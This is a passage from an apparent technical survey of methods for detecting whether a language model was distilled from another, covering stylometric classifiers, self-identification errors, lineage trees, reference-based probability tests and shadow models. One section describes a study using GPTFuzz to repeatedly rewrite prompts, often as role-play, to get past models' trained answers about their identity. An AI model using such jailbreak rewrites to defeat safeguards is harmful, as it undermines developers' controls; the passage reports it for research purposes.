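The signal is mostly in word choice, since shuffling the words lowers accuracy by only about six points. GPT-4o often wrote "certainly" and "overall", while Claude preferred "according to" and "based on". A much simpler classifier that used only the frequencies of words and word pairs still reached 85.5% accuracy. The results for paraphrase and translation show that the content of replies also differs between models. But these classifiers were trained on replies rewritten in the same way as the test replies, and a tester who doesn't know how a text was rewritten would probably do worse.

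In *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise with one model from each of eight families, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V4 Flash. Their classifier identified the right model 81.4% of the time, against 12.5% by chance. Accuracy fell to 55.9% when another model paraphrased each reply in full and the researchers then removed the formatting, capitals and punctuation. They used a simpler classifier than the earlier study and only 799 prompts, so their lower starting accuracy doesn't show that newer models write more alike.

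Accuracy also depended heavily on the task. A classifier trained on other sets of prompts identified which model wrote 95.3% of replies that argued a case or gave advice. It identified only 35.9% of replies that rewrote a supplied text and 39.4% of those that combined several sources, because a model that has to stick closely to someone else's material has little room for its own habits.

### From the author of a text to the author's teacher

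These classifiers choose among models whose writing they have already seen, but a student is a new model. Its writing patterns come from its base model, the teacher's text and any other training its developer gave it, so the tester has to separate the teacher's contribution from the rest.

Sun and colleagues showed that a teacher's habits pass to its students. They trained the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B on the same dialogues written by ChatGPT. A classifier could tell the two models apart 96.5% of the time before this training but only 59.8% afterwards, close to the 50% expected from chance. They also trained two copies of Qwen2.5-7B, one on replies from Llama and one on replies from Gemma. A classifier could tell these copies apart 98.9% of the time, although they had started from identical weights.

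The model whose writing most resembles another's is not necessarily its teacher, since models can come to write alike without direct distillation. Sun and colleagues added Microsoft's Phi-4 to their original five models, then left out one model at a time, trained a classifier on the other five and looked at which of them it named as the author of the missing model's replies. It assigned 82.8% of Grok's replies to ChatGPT, as well as most replies from Claude and Gemini. These results don't establish that ChatGPT taught all three, because the classifier had to choose one of the five models even if none was the teacher.

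Similarity between two models' outputs also doesn't show which model learned from the other. When ChatGPT was the model left out, the classifier assigned 55.9% of ChatGPT's replies to Phi-4. Microsoft trained Phi-4 on a lot of synthetic text, and ChatGPT is far more likely to have been Phi-4's teacher than its student. A tester who didn't know the two models' histories could easily get the relationship backwards.

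Students may not write much like their teachers. Modarres and colleagues tested how well a classifier could tell teacher from student in three pairs of models. It was right 74.6% of the time for Llama-3.1 8B and its student Minitron 4B, 77.9% for Gemma-2 27B and its student Gemma-2 2B, and 99.6% for Mistral-NeMo 12B and its student Minitron 8B. For pairs of ordinary Llama models, accuracy was between 61% and 72%. So a student and its teacher can be easier to tell apart than two releases from the same company.

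Some of a model's recognisable traits do not come from a teacher. *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models* (2025) investigates the causes of such traits by training models from scratch and removing the differences between them one at a time. Modarres and colleagues cite it as evidence that recognisable differences can appear between models that differ only in their random starting weights or in the order of their training data. A teacher's trace has to be detectable beyond this variation.

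### Sentence patterns

Wadhwa and colleagues looked for traces in a student model's outputs that would identify its teacher. They trained each student, a copy of GPT-2, on the outputs of one of five candidate teachers. Their seven datasets covered summarisation, question answering and instruction following.

Comparing the student's wording with each candidate's hardly helped identify the teacher. The similarity scores gave an AUC (area under the curve) of about 0.52, meaning that the true teacher scored higher than a wrong candidate about 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. A student writes its own sentences, and the prompts largely determine their subjects, so it shares many phrases with every candidate and few with its teacher alone. Some models do produce telltale strings, such as the unusual characters frequent in o1's text, but string matching also failed in later tests.

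Wadhwa and colleagues also tried to identify the teacher using perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is according to a model. If a model gives the two tokens of a short text probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, the perplexity is $\sqrt{2 \times 8} = 4$, as if the model had been choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. Choosing the candidate that gave the student's text the lowest perplexity was misleading, probably because some models give high probability to almost any simple, fluent text. Such a model can give the lowest perplexity even if it isn't the teacher.

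What worked better was grammar. A tagger, a program that labels each word with its part of speech, turns a sentence into a sequence of labels. Two sentences with quite different meanings can produce the same sequence:

| Determiner | Noun | Verb | Determiner | Adjective | Conjunction | Adjective | Noun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | film | is | a | charming | and | funny | story |
| The | report | gives | a | short | but | useful | summary |

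The tester then slides a window along the labels. With a window of four labels, the first pattern is determiner–noun–verb–determiner, the next is noun–verb–determiner–adjective, and each sentence yields five patterns. The two sentences share all five patterns but no pair of neighbouring words. Over thousands of outputs, some patterns appear much more often in one model's text than in another's. A classifier can use these frequencies to estimate which candidate teacher a student most resembles.

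Wadhwa and colleagues used such patterns to name the right teacher with an accuracy of roughly 0.5 to 0.7, where chance is 0.2. The range is approximate because the preprint's text and table disagree on some of the figures. Even at an accuracy of 0.6, four in ten identifications are wrong.

Modarres and colleagues found the opposite ranking when they identified authors directly. Word and character sequences reached 80.1%, while a set of features that included part-of-speech patterns reached only 60.7%. Both results can be right. A model's favourite words are easy to recognise in its own text, but a student that favours different words may still pick up its teacher's sentence patterns. The tasks may also matter, since summaries and short answers leave little room for characteristic vocabulary.

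It isn't clear how far the result extends to current models. GPT-2 dates from 2019 and is tiny by today's standards, and each student learned one narrow task from one teacher. A commercial developer might mix text from several teachers with human writing and then train the model further by other means, any of which could weaken the pattern.

### Scoring models for distillation

Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation*, tried to measure how heavily well-known models had been distilled, without training student models themselves. One of their two scores is based on what a model writes about its identity, and the other on how closely its answers resemble those of a reference model.

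The identity score comes from an automated attack. The researchers wrote 50 starting prompts that ask about such things as a model's developer or the location of its headquarters. A program called GPTFuzz rewrote them again and again, often wrapping the question in a role-play, to get past the answer the developer had trained the model to give. GPT-4o-mini then compared each reply with a list of facts about the real model. The score is the share of attempts that produced a contradiction, and Lee and colleagues calculated it in three ways:

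- The loose score counts any contradiction about identity.
- The strict score counts only replies in which the model claims to be another known model, such as Claude or GPT.
- The hard score also requires that the prompt contain no words related to identity and that the reply contain some.

DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.34, 0.25 and 0.07, so nearly three quarters of the cases counted under the strict score disappear under the hard one. This suggests that the prompts led to many of the wrong names. GLM-4-Plus, Qwen-Max and DeepSeek-V3 gave the most suspicious replies, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and ByteDance's Doubao gave almost none.

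Comparing base and instruct models shows why this is a poor measure of distillation. Companies often release a base model and an "instruct" version trained further to answer users. The strict score was 0.211 for the base version of Qwen2.5-72B and 0.000 for the instruct version, and 0.288 and 0.082 for the same versions of Llama 3.1 70B. Lee and colleagues conclude that base models are more heavily distilled, but an instruct model starts from the base model's weights and so has learned from all the same text. The simpler explanation is that the further training taught the instruct model what to call itself.

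Lee and colleagues describe Phi-4 as explicitly designed for distillation from GPT, yet it didn't have the highest identity score. It mostly answered that it came from Microsoft, or from Microsoft and OpenAI together, and the researchers suspect that its developers had curated the data about its identity. A developer who distils a model carefully can therefore get a lower score than one who simply trains on text from the web.

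For the similarity score, a judge model rates two answers to the same question from 1 (very different) to 5 (very similar), based on their style, logic and content. The main reference was the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, and the questions came from three public collections. An earlier version of GPT-4o averaged 4.24, Qwen-Max 4.17, DeepSeek-V3 4.10, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 3.74 and Llama 3.1 70B 3.63.

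To check that the score responds to distillation, Lee and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the evaluation data and found that it rose with each round of training. This is an easy test, because the student was answering questions it had just studied. Their results for Numina, the collection of mathematics problems, allow a harder one:

| Model scored | Compared with | Score |
|---|---|---|
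| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct after three rounds on the evaluation data | GPT-4o | 4.308 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | GPT-4o | 4.310 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | DeepSeek-R1, its teacher | 3.783 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | OpenAI's o1-preview | 3.757 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | DeepSeek-R1, its teacher | 3.249 |

Gemini, which Lee and colleagues consider one of the less distilled models, scores as high as a model trained on the evaluation data. The students that DeepSeek is known to have distilled from R1 score between 3.2 and 3.8 when compared with R1. The 70-billion-parameter student's score barely changes when o1-preview replaces R1 as the reference. Correct solutions to a mathematics problem tend to look alike, so a high score on such a problem may mostly reflect the problem rather than distillation.

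The two measures also disagree with each other. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct has an identity score of zero, but its average similarity to GPT-4o is 4.14, among the highest in the study. Lee and colleagues' claim that most well-known models are highly distilled goes further than either measure can support.

### When a model gives another model's name

The trace that most often attracts public attention is a model calling itself by the wrong name. In December 2024, TechCrunch's *Why DeepSeek’s new AI model thinks it’s ChatGPT* reported that DeepSeek V3 identified itself as ChatGPT and, when asked about DeepSeek's API, gave instructions for OpenAI's. *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (2024) classifies such errors. It treats the wrong instructions as a separate type that typically arises when general training data mention popular services.

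Models from American companies also give wrong names. Neowin noted that Google's Gemini-Pro had identified itself as Wenxin, a model from the Chinese company Baidu, when a user asked in Chinese. *Some models don’t identify with their official name*, an online survey of 102 models, found that 36 of them gave another model's name on at least one prompt. Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, introduced itself as Claude in response to "hi". Claude Sonnet 4.6, asked in Chinese, called itself ChatGPT on one prompt and DeepSeek on another, so a wrong name alone does not prove that a model was distilled from the one it names.

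Distillation can cause a model to identify itself as its teacher. If a developer collects a teacher's replies and leaves in those that begin by introducing the teacher, the student will learn the introduction too.

But a model can also pick up another chatbot's name from the web. People have posted many chatbot replies online, and a developer who gathers web pages will collect many of them without ever querying the chatbot. Lee and colleagues suggest this explanation for the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, which often called itself GPT. If the web is the source, the wrong name should depend on which chatbots are prominent in the language of the question, which fits the Gemini and Claude cases.

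ZenMux's *Data Explorer*, a page of test results from a company that sells access to models, shows how much the language of a prompt can affect how a model identifies itself. Claude Opus 4.8 identified itself correctly every time in English and 99.1% of the time in traditional Chinese characters, but only 67.3% of the time in the simplified characters used in mainland China. Its wrong answers included DeepSeek. Weaker identity training in one script could produce the same gap, so the figures support the web explanation but do not prove it. They also show how much the choice of prompts matters, since ZenMux recorded no errors in Chinese for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which failed in the online survey.

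The wording of a question may also lead a model to misidentify itself. TechRadar's *DeepSeek just insisted it's ChatGPT* reports that DeepSeek, when asked whether it was smarter than Gemini, wrote about itself as ChatGPT. The article suggests that this could be conclusive evidence of distillation, but texts that compare a chatbot with Gemini are very often about ChatGPT, and DeepSeek may simply have followed that pattern. When another editor asked directly whether it was ChatGPT, it answered that it was DeepSeek-V3.

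How strongly a wrong name suggests distillation depends on its false positive rate, which is unknown. If one in five models not distilled from ChatGPT called itself ChatGPT at some point, that answer would multiply the odds of distillation by at most five, even if every model distilled from ChatGPT gave it. A prior probability of 10% would then rise to no more than about 36%.

Of the replies in which Qwen-Max claimed a false identity, 32% referred to Claude. Lee and colleagues also noticed that, under attack, Qwen-Max would first decline to play a role and then introduce itself as Claude, with a structure and wording very close to Claude's own. They took this as a sign that it had absorbed Claude's safety training. A model is less likely to pick up a distinctive way of refusing from web pages than it is to pick up a famous name, although copies of Claude's refusals circulate online.

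A correct name is weak evidence of whether distillation took place, because developers can train a model to give the right answer, as the instruct versions of Qwen2.5 show. In ZenMux's tests, the Claude 5.5 models named themselves correctly every time in all ten languages. A teacher's trace is most likely to survive in models whose developers didn't try to remove it.

### Family trees from word preferences

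Several researchers have borrowed methods from biology to arrange many models in a family tree. There is some reason to expect this to work, because related models produce similar outputs. *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (2026) identified a model's family from a single output 80.4% of the time, but the individual model only 49.6% of the time.

The best-known example uses "slop", the words and phrases that language models overuse. *Using 'Slop Forensics' to Determine Model Ancestry* (2025) describes how the developer Sam Paech has each model write creative texts, lists the words and phrases it uses unusually often, and feeds the lists to software that biologists use to infer evolutionary trees. One of the methods in Paech's *Slop Forensics Toolkit* is parsimony, which looks for the tree that requires the fewest changes in total across all the listed words and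 phrases. Suppose that models A and B overuse "tapestry" and models C and D do not. A tree that pairs A with B needs only one change for this word, on the branch between the two pairs, while a tree that pairs A with C needs at least two.

Parsimony produces a tree for any set of models, even unrelated ones, and it doesn't distinguish a habit learned from a teacher's text from one inherited with the weights. Overused words are also easy to remove. In *Antislop*, Paech describes patterns that appear over 1,000 times more often in model output than in human text, and a fine-tuning method that removes 90% of such slop without harming performance on other tasks. A developer who used this method only to improve a model's style could also erase much of the evidence.

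PhyloLM, by Yax and colleagues, compares models on shorter outputs. It gives every model the same fragments of text to continue. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) explains that PhyloLM compares only the first four characters of each continuation. The method suits models that continue raw text, but a chat model tends to reply to the fragment instead, so Yax and colleagues analysed the two kinds separately.

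*LLM DNA* (2025) summarises each model's behaviour as a vector and builds a tree from the distances between vectors. The tree generally placed models from 2023 before those from 2025, and Llama 2 before Llama 3, although the method did not use release dates. This order depends on where the tree is rooted, and the researchers put the root at the midpoint between the most distant branches. That choice is reasonable if all families change at about the same speed, but the tree suggests that Qwen and Gemma change faster than Llama.

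In *One Token Is Enough*, Bruckner (2026) asked 165 models for one-word answers to ten simple requests, such as a random number from 1 to 100, a favourite colour or the result of a coin flip. Bruckner sent each request in four languages, usually 30 times per language, at a total cost of about $34. The answers were far from random. Qwen3-Max answered 42 every time it was asked in English for a number from 1 to 100, while Claude Sonnet 5 favoured 47 and Llama 3.3 favoured 53.

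The distance between two models is the average Jensen–Shannon divergence between their answers. For distributions $p$ and $q$ with average $m = (p+q)/2$, this is

$$\mathrm{JSD}(p, q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_x p(x)\log_2\frac{p(x)}{m(x)} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_x q(x)\log_2\frac{q(x)}{m(x)}$$

It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they have no answer in common. If one model always answers 42 and another answers 42 half the time and 37 the other half, the value is about 0.31. Bruckner's program builds the tree by repeatedly joining the closest models or groups.

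Bruckner then compared the results with the families that developers document. A model's nearest neighbour belonged to the same family 59.5% of the time, against 18.4% by chance. The tree as a whole, cut into 19 groups, matched the documented families only slightly better than chance, with an adjusted Rand index of 0.023 (0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match). This is partly because 17 unrelated models share the label "other". Even so, the closest pairs in such a tree are much more reliable than its larger branches.

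The nearest neighbours matched the known origin of one model but not of another. Deep Cogito trained Cogito v2.1 from a DeepSeek V3 base, and its three nearest neighbours were all DeepSeek models. Nvidia built a Nemotron model from Llama 3.3, but its answers were closer to those of Qwen models than to those of any Llama model. Bruckner concludes that heavy further training can overwrite the signs of a model's origin. The method also can't cover models that always reason before answering, such as GPT-6 Astra, because it requires the first word a model would produce without deliberation.

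Models from the same company overlap only slightly more in vocabulary than models from different companies. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) compared the words that models use to explain statistics problems and found an average similarity of 0.509 for pairs from the same company and 0.481 for pairs from different companies. Anthropic's models were as similar to OpenAI's as OpenAI's were to one another.

A tree also misrepresents many of these relationships. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) points out that PhyloLM's trees have no root and place every model at the tip of a branch, so they can't show that one model derives from another. A branching tree can't give a model two parents either, so it has to group DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B with either Alibaba's models or DeepSeek's.

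## Testing whether a model finds a teacher's text unusually probable

Training on a teacher's text raises the probability the student assigns to that text, and usually to other text by the same teacher. A tester who can see the suspect model's token probabilities can therefore look for distillation without studying the text it generates. They run text from each candidate teacher through the suspect and record the loss, the average negative log probability per token. A lower loss means the suspect assigns the text a higher probability.

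It is tempting to name the candidate whose text has the lowest loss. But some text is easy for every model to predict. The tester therefore also needs a reference model, usually an earlier version of the suspect, to show how hard the text was before the suspected distillation. Suppose the losses are these:

| Text written by | Suspect's loss | Reference model's loss | Gain over the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
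| Teacher A | 1.20 | 1.50 | 0.30 |
| Teacher B | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

A is the more likely teacher, because the suspect's gain over the reference model is three times as large on A's text as on B's. A gain of 0.30 means that the suspect gives each token of A's text about 35% more probability, on average, than the reference does ($e^{0.30} \approx 1.35$). For B's text the figure is about 11%. The suspect's loss is lower on B's text than on A's, but so is the reference model's, perhaps because B writes in short, formulaic sentences.

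Rawat and colleagues compared several such tests on their 19 students. Using raw probability identified the right teacher for only 2 of them, although guessing among the four candidates would get nearly 5 right on average. Raw probability can do worse than chance because a candidate that writes easily predicted text tends to score highest whichever model taught the student. A common correction, which adjusts the loss for how well the text compresses, got 7 right. These were all seven students of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and none of the other twelve, so answering "Llama" every time would have done as well. Scoring the student's text under each candidate, much as Wadhwa and colleagues did with perplexity, got 9 right. Subtracting the reference model's loss got all 19 right.

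### The reference-based test

The method of Rawat and colleagues has four steps:

1. The tester collects public questions. They don't need to be the ones the developer used.
2. The tester sends the questions to every candidate teacher and cuts the answers to 2,048 tokens, so that length alone can't give the teacher away.
3. For each answer $y$ to a question $x$, the tester computes the loss $\ell_S$ under the suspect and $\ell_R$ under the reference model. The score is the gain over the reference:

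$$f = \ell_R(x, y) - \ell_S(x, y)$$

4. The tester averages each candidate's scores and names the candidate with the highest average. An alternative rule sorts each candidate's scores from highest to lowest, compares the candidates rank by rank, and names the one that wins most often.

The tester needs probabilities from the suspect model and the reference model but only text from the candidate teachers, so a candidate can be a closed commercial model.

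Rawat and colleagues count an identification as correct under whichever of the two rules did better, which slightly favors their method. This hardly affects the result for the 19 students, because the true teacher won at least 99.9% of the rank-by-rank comparisons. Each student had learned from about 1,000 answers to mathematics questions, and the researchers tested it on a different set of mathematics questions. When they tested the students on programming questions instead, the method still identified all 19 teachers.

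The signal also appears early in training. Rawat and colleagues saved copies of a Qwen2.5-1.5B student after every 16 training examples. The first copy was identical to the original because training begins with a step size close to zero. After 32 examples, the test correctly identified each of the three teachers they tried. The researchers tested the student before any other training could weaken the effect, so 32 examples in a commercial model's training might not be detectable.

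A teacher can be harder to identify if it was prompted to change its style. In one experiment, researchers used a prompt template to change Llama 3.3's style and trained four students on its answers. A tester who didn't know about the template identified the teacher of only two students. The tester identified the teacher of three when they first showed each candidate a few of the student's answers, which led the candidates to write in a style closer to the student's.

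The choice of reference model matters even more. For a Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct student of GPT-OSS-120B, the test gave the right answer when the reference was the instruct version of Llama 3.2 or Llama 3.1, and the wrong answer when it was the base version of either. The student differs from a base version because of both Meta's instruction training and the distillation, and the score measures their combined effect. Some models, such as GPT-OSS, have no suitable earlier version to use as the reference.

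### Real students and the role of reasoning traces

Rawat and colleagues also tested seven publicly available students of DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek made six of them, and other researchers trained the seventh, s1.1-32B, on R1's answers. The ten candidate teachers included three Claude models and OpenAI's o1 and o3. The test identified R1 as the teacher of all seven students, although Rawat and colleagues didn't know exactly which prompts, filters or settings the developers had used.

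This success depended on R1's reasoning traces, the working it writes before its final answer. When the researchers removed the traces and kept only the final answers, the test did not identify R1 as the teacher of any of the seven students. R1 won 0.5% of the rank-by-rank comparisons, compared with the 10% expected by chance.

One reason is that removing the trace leaves much less text to test. On one of the two question collections, R1 wrote about 5,100 words per question and its final answers averaged about 280, so removing the trace discards roughly 94% of the evidence. Another is that the remaining text differs in kind from the training data. The students learned to write a long trace before answering, so a bare answer placed directly after the question may be no more probable under them than under the reference model.

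The test can identify a teacher that writes no traces, as it did with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct for all seven of that model's students. The tester seems to need the same kind of text that the student trained on. This is a problem for closed reasoning models, which show users at most a summary of their traces. Rawat and colleagues warn that the missing traces lower o1's scores, so a candidate set that mixes open and closed models favours the open ones. The bias may be smaller if the student learned only from summaries, because the tester can collect those too.

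Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Where Did This Sentence Come From?*, looked at which parts of a trace carry the teacher's influence. They split distilled models' solutions to problems into sentences and computed each sentence's probability under the distilled model, its known teacher and the original student. They attributed a sentence to the teacher if the teacher gave it a much higher probability than the original student did.

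Such sentences were most common near the beginning of a trace, where a model often analyses the problem and plans its next steps. A tester who sees only the end of a reply therefore misses the most informative part. The method assumes the teacher is known, so it isn't a test for distillation. It also needs the teacher's probabilities, which the researchers could get for R1 because its weights are public.

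### Deciding whether there was a teacher at all

For detection, Rawat and colleagues compare the leading candidate's margin over the runner-up, $\delta$, with a threshold $\tau$. In the example at the start of this section, the margin is $0.30 - 0.10 = 0.20$. They choose the threshold that best balances missed students against false detections on models whose teachers are known, and then test whether the margin is reliably above it:

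$$t = \frac{\delta - \tau}{s/\sqrt{N}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of questions and $s$ is the standard deviation of the leader's advantage from one question to the next.

Suppose the leader is ahead by 0.10 on average over 200 questions, with a standard deviation of 0.20. The threshold fitted to all 19 students is 0.067. Testing the lead against this threshold gives $t \approx 2.33$ and a p-value of about 0.010. Because the tester picked the leader from four candidates after seeing the scores, they multiply the p-value by three, the number of rivals, and get 0.031, which is below the usual limit of 0.05. An average lead of 0.05 would fail because it is below the threshold, even though it is significantly different from zero. To count as a detection, the result must also be significant on two separate collections of questions, with the same candidate leading on both.

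Under this rule, Rawat and colleagues detected 13 of the 19 students. To count false detections, they removed the true teacher from the candidate set and used two kinds of threshold. One was fitted on models that included other students of the same teacher, and the other was fitted without any such students.

| True teacher | Students detected | False detections, teacher known in calibration | False detections, teacher unknown in calibration |
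|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 6 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 1 of 7 | 0 of 7 | 0 of 7 |
| All | 13 of 19 | 0 of 19 | 5 of 19 |

The margin depends much more on the teacher than on the student. The two reasoning models, GPT-OSS and Qwen3, leave a strong signal, while Llama's is usually too weak to reach the threshold. If the tester lowers the threshold to detect Llama, a student of GPT-OSS can pass it even when GPT-OSS isn't among the candidates, because another candidate's text is similar enough to GPT-OSS's. An investigator who suspects a teacher that nobody has studied faces the same problem. The experiment included only three teachers, so the explanation is plausible but not proven.

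The test detected six of R1's seven real students, using a threshold fitted on the other students each time. It missed s1.1-32B because, although R1 ranked first on both collections of questions, its margin on one of them was 0.105, below the threshold of 0.176. When the researchers removed R1 from the candidates, the test did not identify any other model as the teacher.

*Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reran the test on new students built from the same families of models. The paper promotes a rival method, but its results are the best available check. On mathematics, the test detected 11 of 19 students. With the true teacher removed, it made 3 false detections when the calibration models included students of that teacher and 10 when they did not. For students trained and tested on conversation, it detected 13 of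 19, and made 5 false detections with such calibration models and 12 without them. When the calibration models included no students of the true teacher, more than half of the students tested therefore produced a false detection, compared with about a quarter in the original study.

Rawat and colleagues also tried the identification test on twelve public models that various developers had made by training R1's students further. Most of this training used reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its own attempts, or had the model play games against itself. On mathematics questions, the test still identified R1 for all twelve. On one collection of conversational prompts it identified R1 for none of them, and on another it did so for four. So although the method worked when they switched from mathematics to programming, a tester can't assume that it will work with any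 set of questions.

The mathematics result may also be less impressive than it looks, because R1's mathematical reasoning is evidently easy to recognise. Jang and colleagues gave the text to two ordinary language models and prompted them to choose which candidate it came from. On mathematics, they chose R1 for 11 or 12 of the twelve models without seeing any probabilities.

The experiment also shows that the wrong reference model can hide distillation. When Jang and colleagues used the student that DeepSeek had already distilled as the reference, the test identified R1 as the teacher for only 3 of the 12 on mathematics. Both models had learned from R1, so the subtraction removed most of R1's effect and left mainly the effect of the later training. A tester could easily make this mistake if a developer has published only versions made after the distillation.

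### Unusual characters from o1

Rawat and colleagues' side test for o1's unusual characters compares two versions of each o1 answer. One keeps the original Unicode characters. The other has a code in place of every character outside ASCII, the basic set of 128 characters that covers plain English text. A bullet point, for example, becomes the six characters \u2022. The two versions have the same content, so if the replacement makes the text less probable under the suspect, relative to the reference model, the suspect may have learned o1's characters. The score is

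$$\Delta = L_{\text{ASCII}} - L_{\text{Unicode}}$$

where $L$ is the suspect's loss minus the reference model's loss.

To get known positives, the researchers trained four models on o1's answers to 1,000 questions and the reasoning summaries that OpenAI's API provides. These models scored between 0.057 and 0.073. The nine controls were Llama and Gemma models that the researchers did not expect to have learned from o1 or o3. Most scored near zero, but all three Gemma 3 controls had statistically significant positive scores. These were gemma-3-12b-it, whose tiny p-value was mentioned earlier, gemma-3-27b-it, which scored 0.0072, and gemma-3-27b-pt, which scored 0.0070.

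The sizes of the scores still separate the two groups, but less cleanly than they first appear to. An older control, gemma-2-9b-it, scored −0.073, which is as far from zero as any o1 student's score but in the opposite direction, so something other than o1 can shift the score by the same amount. The two groups also had different kinds of reference. Each o1 student was compared with its own earlier weights, whereas each control was compared with a model from an earlier release, and many things change between releases. Rawat and colleagues treat the score as a clue that needs support from other evidence. The test requires the same access as their main one and works only for teachers with this habit.

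### Shadow models

To estimate how often independent models would fail a test, a tester can train some, called shadow models, and run the test on them. Chen and Du (2026), in *A Preliminary Study of LLM Distillation Inference*, use shadow models to ask whether a particular suspect learned from a particular teacher. They assume that the teacher's owner has logs of the queries the suspect's developer sent, and can therefore test the suspect on the questions used for distillation.

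The teacher was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and the suspect and shadow models all started from Llama-3.2-3B. The 50 "distilled" shadow models were trained on the teacher's written reasoning, and the 50 "independent" ones on reference answers to the same questions. Each model was trained on a random half of the 500 questions. The two groups had the same base model and training procedure, so they differed mainly in the source of their training text.

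The tester runs the teacher's reasoning for each question through every shadow model and records the average log probability per token. For question $i$, this gives one set of values from the distilled models and another from the independent ones. Chen and Du fit a normal distribution to each, and compare how well the two distributions explain the suspect's value $g_i$:

$$\Lambda = \sum_i \log \frac{p_{\text{distilled},i}(g_i)}{p_{\text{independent},i}(g_i)}$$

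Suppose the distilled shadow models average −0.80 on a question, the independent ones average −1.00, and both groups have a standard deviation of 0.20. A suspect model's score of −0.85 adds 0.25 to its total, because that score is about 1.28 times as likely among the distilled models as among the independent ones. This comparison also corrects for easy questions, since an easy question raises the scores of both groups.

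A single question only weakly separates distilled models from independent ones, with an AUC between 0.64 and 0.67 depending on whether the researchers used log probabilities or one of two similar measures. When they added up the evidence from all the questions, the AUC was 1.0, meaning the two groups didn't overlap. Many weak pieces of evidence can combine to produce this result. If the scores follow normal distributions of equal width, an AUC of 0.67 means that the group averages are about 0.62 standard deviations apart. Adding up 500 independent questions multiplies this separation by $\sqrt{500}$, to about 14 standard deviations. Real questions are not fully independent, but even a much smaller separation would leave almost no overlap.

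To get a p-value, the tester ranks the suspect among the $M$ independent shadow models. If $k$ of them score at least as high as the suspect,

$$p = \frac{1 + k}{M + 1}$$

With $M$ independent shadow models, the smallest possible p-value is $1/(M+1)$, however extreme the suspect's score. Fifty shadow models give a minimum of 0.020, and reaching 0.001 would take 999. At commercial scale, even 50 might be too expensive to train.

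These p-values compare the suspect with actual models rather than with chance. But *Radioactive Feedback* (2026), which uses the same formula in another test, states that the formula is valid only if the suspect is exchangeable with the reference models. This means an innocent suspect must be as likely as any of the independent shadow models to rank first, second or last. A commercial model with a different base model, other training data and a secret training procedure would not meet this condition.

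Chen and Du acknowledge two assumptions that would be hard to satisfy in practice: the test questions must have been in the suspect's training data, and the suspect's developer must have used the same training procedure as the tester. The suspects in the experiment had learned either from the Qwen teacher or from reference answers, so the results don't show how the test would perform on a model that had learned from another teacher's reasoning. Such a model might well assign Qwen's reasoning a higher probability than the independent shadow models do, simply because it has learned to write out its working.

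Rawat and colleagues tested whether a distiller could avoid detection by paraphrasing the teacher's reasoning before training on it. Paraphrasing lowered the suspects' scores, and lowered them further when a Mistral model did it instead of the teacher. Every suspect still scored above all 20 independent shadow models, but the suspects' scores now lay between those of the independent and distilled shadow models. Training new distilled shadow models on paraphrased text restored a clear result. Paraphrasing may interfere more with identifying the teacher than with detecting distillation. Rawat and colleagues leave open which model their test would identify if one teacher wrote the text and another rewrote it.

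### Finding the questions used for distillation

Chen and Du assume that the tester knows some of the training questions. Membership inference means finding out whether a given text was in a model's training data. Zhang, Choi and colleagues (2025) apply it to distillation in *Detecting Distillation Data from Reasoning Models*. They are mainly concerned with contamination, because if a developer used benchmark questions to distil a model, its benchmark scores will be too high.

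It is easy to detect that a model was trained on a teacher's text when the tester has the complete training example. For a Qwen2.5-7B model trained on about 800 questions with answers and reasoning from Google's Gemini, the perplexity of question and response together separated training examples from unseen ones with an AUC of 0.972. But outsiders rarely have the teacher's exact response. The perplexity of the question alone did no better than chance, with an AUC of 0.444, because the developer had trained the model to predict only the responses.

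Zhang and colleagues therefore look at the probabilities of the tokens that the model itself writes in reply. A distilled model tends to be almost certain of each token when it has seen the question in training, and less certain when it has not. The difference is clearest at the beginning of the reply, so they use only the first 300 tokens. Their score is

$$\frac{1}{E}\sum_{i} (1 - p_i)^{0.6}$$

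where $p_i$ is the probability of the $i$-th token and $E$ is the number of tokens with a probability below 1. A low score suggests that the question was in the training data. If a reply had only four tokens, with probabilities of 0.99, 0.99, 0.98 and 0.95, the score would be about 0.10. For probabilities of 0.99, 0.90, 0.70 and 0.50, it would be about 0.36.

The method worked well in some cases and poorly in others. The best AUC in the main experiments on Qwen models was 0.918, for Qwen2.5-32B trained on the Gemini data. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of unseen questions, the method caught 47% of the training questions. For models trained on a similar collection with reasoning from DeepSeek-R1, the AUC was only between 0.56 and 0.65. The amount of training also mattered. For the 7B model trained on the Gemini data, the AUC was 0.855 after five passes through the data but 0.579 after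 three. When the tester had only paraphrased versions of the questions, the AUC was between 0.62 and 0.69 across three model sizes.

The method doesn't show who wrote the answers, because a model trained on human solutions could assign equally high probabilities to its replies to those questions. The method needs only the log probability of each token the model produces, which some commercial services return. But those first 300 tokens belong to the reasoning trace, which commercial reasoning models usually hide.

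### Image models

Shi and colleagues developed a test for image models that needs neither training questions nor a reference model. They use the student's weights to train a generator, a network that produces artificial images. The student classifies these images with high confidence, and they statistically resemble its training data. They then show the images to the student and to each candidate teacher, and identify the teacher as the candidate whose probabilities are closest to the student's.

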